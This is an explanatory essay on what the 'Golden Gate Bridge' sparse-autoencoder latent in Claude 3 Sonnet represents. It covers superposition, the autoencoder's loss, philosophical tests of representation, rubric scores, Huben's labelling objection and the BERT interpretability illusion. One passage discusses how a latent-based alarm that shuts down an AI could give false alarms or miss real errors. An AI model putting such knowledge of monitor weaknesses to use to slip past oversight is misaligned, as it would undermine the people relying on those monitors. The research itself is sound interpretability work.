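# The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet: what the evidence shows it represents

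## The model, the sparse autoencoder and the latent

The Golden Gate Bridge latent is one unit in a small neural network that Anthropic researchers trained in 2024 to break the internal activity of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized language model, into parts. The unit is active when Claude 3 Sonnet processes text about the bridge. When the researchers set its activation far above its normal range, the model described itself as the bridge. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) presents the unit as the first of four simple examples of "features". The paper uses that word both for a meaningful concept inside the model and for a unit of the small network used to search for such concepts, so the two are easy to confuse. "Latent" refers only to the unit and leaves open what it represents.

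### Tokens, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. This running total is called the residual stream. Layers can also bring in information from earlier tokens, so by the middle of the model the vector at "Bridge" can depend on the "Golden Gate" before it. After the last layer, the model uses the vector to predict the next token.

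The individual numbers in such a vector mean little by themselves, and Templeton and colleagues relied on two hypotheses about how the whole vector carries meaning. One is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents concepts as directions in the space of possible vectors. If this is right, there may be a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the further the residual stream extends along it, the more strongly the concept is present.

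According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can also represent more of these directions than it has dimensions. A space of 10,000 dimensions has room for only 10,000 directions at exact right angles, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.01, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, a reading along one picks up faint traces of the others. This interference stays low as long as few concepts are present at once, which is true of most text. For example, a sentence about a bridge rarely concerns immunology as well.

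Neither hypothesis is settled. Templeton and colleagues called them useful but not well tested. A month before their paper came out, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) compared superposition to caloric, a discarded theory of heat that still led to sound results about engines. The sharpest challenge came in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. Many researchers had adopted superposition because single neurons, the hidden units inside each layer's processing block, seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata argues that the early evidence for this was misread. He estimates that in one modern model, Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (a pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation) have one main function.

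Other work from 2026 supports the same view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the units of sparse autoencoders. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number of them, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest.

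This dispute is mainly about whether researchers need a learned dictionary. It does not show that any particular latent is mislabelled, and it is largely compatible with the idea of directions, because each neuron also adds to the residual stream along its own direction. But a latent may only summarise what a few interpretable neurons already do. Templeton and colleagues tested a simple version of this possibility on a random subset of latents from their smallest dictionary. For 82% of them, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. Most of these latents are therefore not copies of single neurons, though a latent could still summarise several. The test did not cover the bridge latent, which belongs to a different dictionary.

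### How the autoencoder works

If each vector is a sum of a few directions from a very large set, a large enough sample of vectors should make it possible to recover that set. The general method is called dictionary learning. A sparse autoencoder is an approximation to it that takes little compute and has two layers, an encoder and a decoder.

The encoder takes the residual stream vector **x** at one token and computes a number for every latent *i*:

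$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

The dot product measures how far **x** extends along the latent's encoder weights **e**<sub>i</sub>, and the bias *b*<sub>i</sub> shifts the result up or down. ReLU replaces every negative result with zero, so a latent is either off or on to some positive degree. The decoder then tries to rebuild the vector from whichever latents are on:

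$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F$$

Here *F* is the number of latents, **c** is a constant, and **d**<sub>i</sub> is the decoder direction, which latent *i* adds to the residual stream when it is active. The encoder weights determine when a latent is active and the decoder direction determines what it contributes, and the two need not match. Anthropic similarly described features as "representations" when one looks back towards the input and "actions" when one looks forward towards the output.

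Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, on average over the sample:

$$L = |\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}|^2 + \lambda\,(a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_F), \qquad a_i = f_i(\mathbf{x})\,|\mathbf{d}_i|$$

The bars stand for the length of a vector, so the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases in proportion to each latent's activation *a*<sub>i</sub>, or how strongly it is on. λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Templeton and colleagues used a λ of 5, after scaling the vectors so that their average squared length equalled the number of dimensions. Neither term measures whether a latent is meaningful or whether Claude 3 Sonnet uses its direction later on. The researchers acknowledge that the loss is only a proxy for what they want.

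To illustrate the steps, suppose the residual stream has three dimensions and the dictionary has four latents. At the token "Bridge" in "the Golden Gate Bridge", let **x** be (3.2, 1.0, 0.1) and the decoder constant be zero. The numbers and labels are invented.

| Latent | Encoder weights | Bias | After ReLU | Decoder vector | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | (0.5, 0, 0) | −0.1 | 1.5 | (2, 0, 0) | 3.0 |
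| The word "bridge" | (0, 1, 0) | −0.2 | 0.8 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.8 |
| San Francisco | (−0.2, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0 |
| Cooking | (0, −1, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | 0 |

For the first latent, the encoder computes 0.5 × 3.2 − 0.1 = 1.5. For the San Francisco latent, it computes −0.64 + 0.1 = −0.54, which ReLU turns into zero, and the cooking latent also becomes zero. The decoder adds the contributions of the two remaining latents, 1.5 × (2, 0, 0) and 0.8 × (0, 1, 0), to get (3.0, 0.8, 0). This is close to the original, with a squared error of 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.09. With λ set to 0.1 to suit these small numbers, the penalty is 0.1 × (3.0 + 0.8) = 0.38. Dropping the second latent would lower the penalty by 0.08 but raise the error by 0.96, so training would keep it.

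The reconstruction falls a little short in every dimension. The sparsity penalty causes the same shortfall in real dictionaries. Researchers call this shrinkage, and Templeton and colleagues believe it does significant harm.

From here on, this section uses the last column of the table, activation, which is the number after ReLU multiplied by the length (the norm) of the decoder vector. That length is 2 for the first latent and 1 for the rest. If the penalty left out this length, training could shrink the first latent's number from 1.5 to 0.015 and stretch its decoder vector from (2, 0, 0) to (200, 0, 0). The reconstruction would stay the same, but the penalty for using the latent would almost vanish. The product is 3.0 in both cases, so it gives a stable measure of how strongly the latent is on. Anthropic's earlier work avoided this problem by fixing every decoder vector at length one. Anthropic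 considered the switch to the new penalty the most important change in its method since 2023. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues describe a later version with a learned threshold for each latent.

### Three dictionaries for one layer

The model under study was version 3.0 of Claude 3 Sonnet, released on 4 March 2024. It was the fine-tuned model that customers were using, not the raw model produced by the first stage of training. Anthropic has not published its size, and outsiders cannot run the experiments on it.

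Templeton and colleagues worked on the residual stream halfway through the model. They expected abstract concepts to be most common there, and the residual stream is smaller than the neuron layers, so working with it takes less compute. The residual stream also combines the output of all earlier layers, which helps when the model spreads a concept over several of them. If later layers supply part of a concept, a sparse autoencoder trained on the middle layer will miss that part.

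They trained three dictionaries on this one layer, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, which for the largest dictionary is fewer than one in 100,000. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. The unexplained variance, up to 35%, may well include some of what the model represents about the bridge.

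The researchers counted a latent as dead if it stayed at zero over a sample of 10 million tokens. By this measure, about 2% of the latents in the smallest dictionary were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest therefore had about 12 million working latents out of 34 million.

The sparse autoencoder was trained only on text, similar to part of Claude 3 Sonnet's own training data. That text included no transcripts in the chat format for which Anthropic had fine-tuned the model. The photographs that activate the bridge latent and the chat prompts used in the steering experiments are therefore both kinds of input that the autoencoder was not trained on.

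### The label and the two claims

In the label 34M/31164353, "34M" identifies the dictionary, the largest of the three, and "31164353" is the latent's number within it. The number is arbitrary because Anthropic's training method starts the decoder vectors in random directions. People later described the latent as "Golden Gate Bridge" based on the texts that activate it.

Because there were millions of latents, the researchers mostly searched with targeted prompts. They gave the model a short text about the subject they were looking for and listed the latents that activated most strongly on a chosen token. Automatically written labels helped them see what each latent responded to. Often, many of the top latents were for punctuation or particular words. In those cases, the researchers used several prompts and kept only the latents active on all of them. They could also add "negative" prompts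 to exclude latents that were also active on unrelated material.

For the token "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the list begins with 34M/31164353, the strongest latent at this token. Next come a latent for the word "bridge" in several languages, one for words in phrases involving "Golden Gate", one for the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and one for names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square. These other latents also carry information relevant to the bridge. A latent at the top of the list for a phrase is active on that phrase by construction, so the evidence for what it represents has to come from elsewhere.

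Templeton and colleagues wanted to show that their descriptions fit both what the latents represent and how they function in the network, so they set out to establish two claims about each of their four examples. The first is specificity, meaning that when the latent is active, the concept is reliably present in the context. The second is influence on behaviour, meaning that changing the latent's activation, for instance by clamping it to a high value, produces relevant changes in what the model writes. They chose these four latents because their interpretations were straightforward, and did not present them as typical of the rest. Neither claim covers sensitivity, which is how reliably the latent is active when the bridge comes up. They found sensitivity harder to measure and made only a basic check of it.

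The paper first appeared on Anthropic's research site on 21 May 2024, without an abstract. In an announcement for general readers, Anthropic argued from the steering results that the features are probably a faithful part of how the model represents the world. In May 2026 the researchers posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv with an abstract that ends more cautiously: "we lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether our features faithfully capture model computations." In the body of the paper, they similarly list as a limitation that it is unclear what the "ground truth" for such a method would be.

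Does latent 34M/31164353 represent the Golden Gate Bridge itself, and does Claude 3 Sonnet use it that way? Or is it only a direction correlated with the bridge, such as one for San Francisco landmarks in general or one that makes the model more likely to talk about the bridge?

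## What it would mean for the latent to represent the bridge

In its summary of the research for general readers, Anthropic described the latent as "sensitive to mentions of" the Golden Gate Bridge. A few days later, in a notice about a public demonstration, it called the latent "the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge". The first description is about when the latent is active, and the second is about what it represents. A latent can fit the first without fitting the second. For example, latent 1M/887839 in the smallest dictionary is sensitive to mentions of the bridge, but it is not a concept of the bridge, because it responds to popular tourist attractions in general, including the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel.

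### Four readings

At least four accounts of latent 34M/31164353 fit the fact that it is active on ordinary sentences about the bridge.

- On the phrase reading, the latent marks the name "Golden Gate", in English or in translation. What the text is about makes no difference.
- On the concept reading, it marks the bridge itself as something that the text or picture is about, under any name or description, and later layers use it to work out what to write.
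- On the cluster reading, it marks a group of things in which the bridge is the most typical or most frequent member. The obvious candidates are San Francisco landmarks and famous bridges.
- On the output reading, it pushes the model towards writing about the bridge, whatever the input. It is active when such text is likely to come next, and it keeps no record of what the input was about.

The phrase, cluster and output readings are all versions of the association reading. In each, the latent is associated with the bridge but does not represent it.

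The concept and output readings are hard to separate because a latent that marks the bridge will usually also make bridge words more likely. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) attribute this to training, which rewards a model only for its predictions, so the model learns to tell two kinds of input apart only if this helps it choose what comes next. The two readings differ on whether the latent does anything besides promote bridge words. If it marks the bridge, it should also affect the model's output when the correct answer is a year or a place name.

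The phrase "the bridge itself" also needs qualifying, because Claude 3 Sonnet knows the bridge only from text and pictures. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Mollo and Millière, 2023) discusses the separate question of whether such a model's internal states can refer to things in the world. The concept reading requires only the weaker claim that the latent tracks the bridge as a subject.

### Why correlation is not enough

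Philosophers have long held that correlation cannot settle what an internal state is about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem to neural networks. Suppose that a certain brain state occurs whenever a person sees a dog. A pattern of reflected light and an image on the retina also precede the state every time, so the correlation does not single out the dog. Now suppose that a horse in poor light sometimes triggers the same state. We would normally say that the person mistook the horse for a dog, but the correlation fits equally well with a state that means "dog, or horse in poor light", in which case the person made no mistake.

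Both difficulties arise for the bridge latent. The bridge, the things people have written about it and the words in the prompt form a causal chain, and the latent correlates with all three. It also activates weakly on some other San Francisco landmarks. These activations could be noise in a latent for the bridge or correct activations of a latent for the bridge and its surroundings. We can't tell which from a list of the texts that activate the latent, however long the list is.

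Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish three things that scientists mean by "representation": a state that carries information, a state that carries useful information or has a form the rest of the system could use, and a state that the rest of the system does use. In the first and loosest sense, any internal state that varies with the input represents it, and misrepresentation is impossible. The autoencoder provides some evidence for the second sense. Its encoder picks out the bridge with a single dot product and a threshold, which later layers could also compute, but this doesn't show that they do.

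### Conditions for representation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes a stricter standard with three criteria. A pattern of activity represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding presents these criteria as elements that many philosophical theories share, not as a complete theory, and gives a test for each.

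The measure of information is mutual information. Let *Z* be whether a passage is about the bridge, and let *h* be the model's activity:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

*H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about *Z* in bits, and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains once the activity *h* is known. Harding shows that the information is present by using a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict the property from the activity. The bridge latent's encoder is similar to a probe, but it was trained without labels. The latent's strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, so it almost certainly meets the information criterion.

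But this criterion is easy to meet. Suppose that of 100 passages, 25 are about the bridge, 25 are about Alcatraz and 50 are about neither. The uncertainty about whether a passage is about the bridge is 0.81 bits. A latent that is on for exactly the bridge passages removes all of it. A latent that is on for both the bridge and Alcatraz passages leaves 0.5 bits, so it carries 0.31 bits of information about the bridge. A landmark latent therefore also meets the criterion, and information alone is not enough to distinguish the concept reading from the cluster reading.

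To test use, Harding proposes removing the information about one property and leaving the rest of the activity unchanged. If the model uses that information, its output should get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model has to choose between "is" and "are" after "the man with the children". If it becomes unsure between the two, the experimenter has probably removed information about number, but if it switches to "was", something else has changed.

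A suitable prompt for the bridge latent would be "The suspension bridge across the mouth of San Francisco Bay opened in". The answer is 1937, and the nearby Bay Bridge opened in 1936. On the concept reading, setting the latent to zero should make the model less sure which bridge the text means, moving some probability from 1937 to 1936. It should not affect the model's answer about what year the prison on Alcatraz closed. If the latent represents San Francisco landmarks, the Alcatraz answer should become less accurate too. On the output reading, neither answer should change much, because giving a year is not talking about the bridge. On the phrase reading, the latent should already be inactive on this prompt, so setting it to zero would change nothing.

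Templeton and colleagues ran an experiment of this type on other latents. They asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, set each active latent to zero in turn, and measured how far this moved the model from "Sacramento" towards "Albany". The five latents with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. When the question was about the team's biggest rival, setting the California and Los Angeles latents to zero had little effect, which is the kind of selective damage Harding asks for. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects, so strong activation is a poor guide to whether the model uses a latent. The researchers called the example somewhat cherry-picked, and its latents come from the smallest dictionary.

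A negative result would be harder to interpret. Other latents, including the one for "Golden Gate" phrases, also carry information about the bridge, as does the part of the activity that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. If the model still answered 1937, it might be relying on one of these. This is why Harding wants the experimenter to reduce the information available to every plausible probe, which setting one latent to zero does not do.

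The misrepresentation criterion requires a standard of error. Suppose we show the model a photograph of Lisbon's 25 de Abril Bridge, a suspension bridge of similar colour, and it answers that the bridge is in San Francisco. If the latent was on, and setting it to zero made the model answer "Lisbon", then the activation was an error and explains the wrong answer. This also partly solves Fodor's problem. The later layers used the activation as a sign of the bridge in San Francisco, and Landau and Keren stress that content depends partly on what the rest of the system does with a state. This counts against the reading that the latent means "the Golden Gate Bridge or a lookalike", on which the activation would have been correct.

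Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, does not accept this criterion. The paper gives four conditions that are together sufficient for representation: a state carries information about something, the system can exploit this information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to that thing, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind the behaviour. Yetman leaves out possible error on the grounds that accuracy by itself explains neither success nor failure, since a map of Toronto that shows only the highways correctly will serve a driver who stays on them.

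That is a reasonable position on whether language models have representations at all, which is Yetman's main question. A standard of error is more useful for choosing between four readings of one latent, because without one, a defender of any reading can count each stray activation as part of the latent's meaning. Yetman's account is still helpful because it expects a representation to explain behaviour across many tasks, as a map helps with any route through a city, while Harding ties representation to a particular task. So a latent for the bridge should matter in trivia, translation, directions and descriptions of photographs. Yetman's account covers only states that are supposed to fit the world, such as beliefs, and not states that the world is supposed to fit, such as goals. On the output reading, the latent would be closer to a goal.

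Beckmann and Queloz use this latent as their main example. They grant that activating on mentions of the bridge is not enough to show that the latent represents it, because a latent for bridges or famous landmarks would also activate on them. They take the specificity of the latent's strongest activations to rule this out. They also consider the sceptical view that a latent could correlate specifically with the bridge without representing it, and answer it with the steering results, in which raising the latent's activation made the model talk about the bridge. They conclude that the model has a functional analogue of conceptual understanding. To account for representational error, they cite Mollo and Millière's argument that training selects internal states for their effects and so gives them functions, which they can fail to perform.

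Both main steps in the case for the concept reading are weaker than they appear. The strongest activations are only some of the evidence, and the 2024 commentary *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that most of the latent's activations have nothing to do with the bridge. Steering shows that the direction can change the output. But if the output reading were correct, we would also expect the model to talk about the bridge when the latent is forced on, so this result does not favour the concept reading.

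### Hard cases

An ordinary mention of the bridge in a travel article contains the name, the bridge, a San Francisco landmark and a good chance of more bridge talk. All four readings lead one to expect strong activation there. Bayes' rule makes the consequence exact:

$$\frac{P(\text{concept}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{phrase}\mid\text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{concept})}{P(\text{phrase})}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{concept})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{phrase})}$$

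If strong activation on an ordinary mention has a probability of 0.95 on both readings, the likelihood ratio is 1, and even a thousand such mentions don't change the odds. But if strong activation on a description that never names the bridge has a probability of 0.9 on the concept reading and 0.1 on the phrase reading, a single positive result multiplies the odds in favor of the concept reading by nine. These numbers are invented, but they show why the evidence has to come from cases where the bridge appears without its usual associations, or they appear without it. Harding similarly recommends experiments on inputs where properties that usually occur together do not.

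In the table, "strong" means the latent is about as active as it is on a plain mention of the bridge. Only the first two texts contain the words "Golden Gate".

| Case | Phrase | Concept | Cluster | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Golden Gate strait, in a text about tides | Strong | Weak or off | Strong for San Francisco landmarks, off for famous bridges | Off, unless the bridge is about to come up |
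| Golden Gate Park | Strong | Weak or off | Strong for landmarks, off for bridges | Off, unless the bridge is about to come up |
| The Bay Bridge | Off | Weak or off | Strong for both | Off, unless a comparison is likely |
| Lisbon's 25 de Abril Bridge | Off | Weak or off | Off for landmarks, strong for bridges | Off, unless a comparison is likely |
| A description that never names the bridge | Off | Strong | Strong for both | Strong if the text is about to name or discuss it |
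| A picture of the bridge without text | Off | Strong | Strong for both | Strong if the reply is likely to mention it |
| A conversation about Alcatraz | Off | Weak or off | Strong for landmarks, off for bridges | Off until the conversation turns to the bridge |

No single case is decisive. Golden Gate Park separates the phrase reading from the concept reading, but strong activation there would also fit a latent for San Francisco landmarks. Activation on a description that doesn't name the bridge counts against the phrase reading, but it doesn't show whether the latent represents the bridge or a cluster of related things. The Bay Bridge and Alcatraz are better tests of that. To isolate the output reading, an experimenter would have to keep the subject fixed and vary what comes next, for instance by showing the same picture with a question about the bridge and then with one about the weather.

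The wording of a test also matters. Beckmann and Queloz list several descriptions of the bridge that a model might encounter. One mentions the Golden Gate strait and so contains the phrase "Golden Gate". Another, "San Francisco's most famous landmark", could equally activate a latent for landmarks. A cleaner description would be "the orange suspension bridge that drivers cross from Marin County into the city". The Lisbon case has a similar problem. One of the twenty texts that activate the latent most strongly appears to describe a different bridge, but it compares that bridge's colour to the Golden Gate Bridge's by name, so the activation is consistent with every reading.

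The phrase reading could also explain the cases where the name does not appear. A model that recognises the bridge in a picture may retrieve its name internally before writing anything, and the latent might mark that retrieved name. This version is weaker than the original phrase reading and much closer to the concept reading. Questions that do not require the name, such as the one about the opening year, would help to distinguish it from the concept reading.

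Weak activations are the hardest to interpret. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that when a latent stands for a particular thing, its activation measures how salient that thing is in the context, not how closely the input resembles it. Weak activation in a conversation about Alcatraz could then mean that the bridge, which is visible from the island, is slightly relevant. It could equally mean that the latent represents a cluster of landmarks and Alcatraz is a less typical member. Changing the topic would help distinguish these explanations. A latent for the bridge should become more active when the conversation turns to the view from the island and less active when it turns to the prison cells, while a latent for landmarks should change little because both topics concern the same landmark. Similarly, a description of a reddish suspension bridge may activate a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge,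 but the activation should fall once the text mentions Lisbon, which should not happen with a latent for famous bridges.

### Is the difference only one of degree?

A critic could accept these tests and still deny that a concept is more than a strong association. This view has respectable support in philosophy. *Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science of the Mind* (2024) explains that internalists think something is the concept of a coyote because of its relations to other representations, such as those of fur, four legs and a distinctive howl, while externalists think it is the concept of a coyote because coyotes in the world tend to activate it. A language model learns mostly from relations between words, so the internalist view seems a natural fit. The concept of the bridge would then be a dense enough set of associations with orange paint, cables,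 fog and San Francisco, with no sharp line between it and a sparser set. The critic can also point out that, for Harding, experimental support for a representation comes in degrees, and the threshold for calling something a representation depends on what researchers want to explain.

Harding's degrees, however, are mainly degrees of evidence, and evidence can support a reading more or less strongly even when the readings themselves differ in more than degree. These readings differ in which cases the latent gets wrong, which a single measure of strength does not record. Suppose that 99% of the mentions of "Golden Gate" in some body of text refer to the bridge. A latent for the phrase would be an excellent indicator of the bridge there, but it would be off for every description of the bridge that doesn't use the name. Even if the figure were 100%, making the association perfect, the latent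 would still miss those descriptions.

An internalist can accept this reply, because the relations that make up a concept have a structure that mere association lacks. The bridge is *in* San Francisco and *has* orange paint. Association, at least as mutual information measures it, is symmetric. As Yetman notes, if one thing carries information about another, the second also carries information about the first. A story could test whether a latent represents the bridge or responds to things associated with it. Suppose the city paints the bridge grey and renames it the Pacific Bridge, and the story uses only the new name from then on. The story is still about the same bridge, but many of the usual associations are gone. A latent for the bridge should be active at "Pacific Bridge", and the model should depend on it to answer which county lies at the northern end. A latent that responds to the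 familiar cues should become less active as they disappear.

The critic is right that some questions about content may have no answer. Harding allows that if two properties are so closely correlated in the training data that no experiment can change one while holding the other fixed, it may be indeterminate which of them the system represents. This could be true of the bridge and "the bridge as people write about it". It is much less plausible for the bridge and Alcatraz, Golden Gate Park or the Bay Bridge, because people often write about one without the other in ordinary text.

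## What text activates the latent, strongly and weakly

Most of the evidence that the latent is specific to the bridge comes from one experiment, in which a second language model graded the texts that activate it. Templeton and colleagues needed a grader because their earlier method relied on a program recognising text by its characters. That worked for latents for Arabic script or DNA sequences, but no set of characters identifies every text about the Golden Gate Bridge.

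### The rubric test

The researchers sampled about 1,000 nonzero activations of the latent from the dictionary's training text. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model in the same family, then scored how well their description of the latent fitted each one. The researchers checked some of the scores by hand.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 3 | The description cleanly identifies the text that activates the latent |
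| 2 | The description is only loosely related to that text, or it relates to the context close by |
| 1 | The description is vaguely related to the context, or relates to a part of it further away |
| 0 | The description is irrelevant to the whole context, compared with ordinary internet text |

Templeton and colleagues report that essentially all of the latent's strongest activations occur on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occur on references to other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments. Claude 3 Opus judged all the texts with strong activations highly consistent with the latent's description, and its scores fell as the activation weakened.

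The scores for strongly activating texts rule out several readings of the latent. A latent for the word "Golden" would be strongly active on text about golden retrievers, and a latent for famous bridges would be strongly active on text about the Brooklyn Bridge, so both would have received low scores. The scores also count against a latent for the phrase "Golden Gate", because people often write about Golden Gate Park, and strong activation there would fit the description only loosely. However, a latent for the full name "Golden Gate Bridge" would score well. The researchers print five of the twenty texts that activate the latent most strongly, and all five contain that name. They are about a park beside the bridge, guards protecting it, a trip to see it before sunset, a fort beneath it and the colour of another bridge.

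The published scores also use only one description. If Claude 3 Opus had scored the same activations against "San Francisco landmarks" and "the name Golden Gate Bridge", the results could have shown which description fits best across the whole range of activations. Because every text in the sample had activated the latent, the test could not measure sensitivity, which is how often the latent activates when a text refers to the bridge.

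### Five explanations for the weak activations

Templeton and colleagues give five possible reasons why the latent is less specific at weaker activations, and these have different consequences for the concept and association readings.

The strength of the activation might represent Claude 3 Sonnet's confidence that the bridge is present. A moderate activation on an unnamed red suspension bridge would then mean that it is possibly the Golden Gate Bridge. This would favour the concept reading, because the latent would represent the same particular thing at every strength. This hypothesis explains the weak activations on similar bridges better than those on Alcatraz, which is unlikely to be confused with the bridge.

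Alternatively, the latent might be strongest for central examples and weaker for related ideas. "Scaling Monosemanticity" gives the bridge latent as an example, since it appears to be weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. This favours the cluster reading, though the bridge may also be slightly relevant to a text about Alcatraz.

Two of the explanations treat the weak activations as errors, and both are compatible with the concept reading. The first is that the autoencoder may be unable to separate the bridge from neighbouring concepts, even if Claude 3 Sonnet represents the bridge cleanly. We would then expect weak activations on things like the Bay Bridge. The second is that the error may arise in Claude 3 Sonnet itself, through interference from the directions of other concepts, in which case we would expect many of the weak activations to have no obvious link to the bridge.

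Finally, the description may be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low activations. This amounts to the association reading, and supporting it would require another description that scores well at every strength. The transit infrastructure latent, another of the paper's four examples, shows how a description could be slightly wrong. Its weak activations include repair instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts. The researchers cite this as a case where weak activations keep some connection to the label, but it could equally mean that the label is too narrow and the latent marks passages through things in general.

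### Huben's objection

Robert Huben, who had worked on sparse autoencoders, objected to the latent's name in his newsletter, *From AI to ZI*, on 3 June 2024, about two weeks after the paper came out. He compared the name to calling water "the drowning liquid". His post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, accepts that the latent corresponds to the bridge at very high activations, but says that text at the median activation is "irrelevant" to the bridge by the paper's own rubric. He estimated by eye from the published graph that the label describes the latent well only at the strongest activations, which make up less than 10% of the total.

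Huben also thought that the way Anthropic displayed its examples hid the problem. Templeton and colleagues divide the range from zero to the maximum activation into equal intervals and show random examples from each. If there were ten intervals with the same number of examples from each, and the lowest interval contained 90% of all activations, only a tenth of the examples would come from it. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests printing the share of activations next to each interval.

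This matters if someone wants to use a latent as an alarm. Huben gives the example of a system that shuts down an AI when a latent for code errors is active too often. If most of that latent's activations have nothing to do with code errors, the system will raise many false alarms, and using a higher threshold to reduce these will make it miss some real errors.

The objection gives only limited support to the association reading. A text about Alcatraz should score at least 1, because it is more relevant to the bridge than an average web page is. If the text that typically activates the latent scores 0, it is probably not about a San Francisco landmark. Interference or an imperfect dictionary explains such activations better than a latent for landmarks does.

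A very selective latent can also have a large share of irrelevant activations, because the bridge is a rare subject. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 tokens in a sample of 10 million are about the bridge, and that the latent is on at all 10 of them and at 90 others. Then 90% of its activations are irrelevant, but it is off at more than 99.999% of the tokens that aren't about the bridge. A token where it is on has a one in ten chance of being about the bridge, compared with one in a million for a token picked at random from the sample.

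### Counting activations or weighting them

Templeton and colleagues had partly answered the objection in advance. They do not expect very weak activations to mean much, and they argue that the largest ones have the most impact on the model's behaviour. In the comments on *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a former co-author of Huben's made a similar point and proposed a measure that takes strength into account:

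$$\text{weighted share} = \frac{\text{sum of activations on bridge texts}}{\text{sum of activations on all texts}}$$

Suppose a latent activates 1,000 times. It activates 900 times at a strength of 0.05 on unrelated texts, and 100 times at a strength of 0.8 on texts about the bridge.

| Measure | Unrelated texts | Bridge texts | Share for the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of activations | 900 | 100 | 10% |
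| Total activation | 45 | 80 | 64% |
| Total squared activation | 2.25 | 64 | 97% |

The last row matters for how well the autoencoder reconstructs the residual stream. An active latent adds a vector whose length equals its activation. If the reconstruction is otherwise exact, leaving that vector out increases the squared error by the square of the activation. Removing all 900 weak activations would therefore add much less error than removing the 100 strong ones. This helps explain why, as Templeton and colleagues observed, setting weak activations to zero can make latents more specific without adding much reconstruction error.

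Counting activations is the right measure for an alarm that goes off whenever the latent is active. Weighting them by strength is better for determining what the latent represents, because it comes closer to measuring what the latent contributes to the model. But it still assumes that a contribution matters in proportion to its size. The commenter acknowledged that removing weak activations makes the model's predictions somewhat worse, and suggested that other computations might use them. For instance, a later unit might combine a weak bridge activation with positive sentiment. If so, the weak activations have a function that the label doesn't describe.

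A strong activation does not guarantee a large effect either, as the Kobe Bryant experiment showed. On that prompt and one other, Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.12 between a latent's activation and the effect of setting it to zero. This correlation is across different latents, so a given latent could still have more effect when it is more active. But it means even the bridge latent's strongest activations could be unimportant to some of the model's answers.

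Huben, replying to the commenter, suggested treating a latent as off until it reaches about half its maximum. Under that rule, the label "Golden Gate Bridge" fits the latent well. However, researchers would be imposing this cutoff, and later layers of Claude 3 Sonnet receive the weak activations too.

### Labels based on the strongest examples

Researchers already had reason to be careful with labels of this kind. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT, an early language model from Google, and looked at the ten sentences in each dataset that activated each neuron most strongly. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora, a question site, were questions about the meanings of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with dates, and those from novels described people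 taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who had seen only one of these three datasets would have given the neuron a confident label that failed on the other two.

The same was true of other neurons. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. Pairs of annotators also looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Random directions looked as meaningful to them as neurons did. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons and 82% of those for random directions, but in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences.

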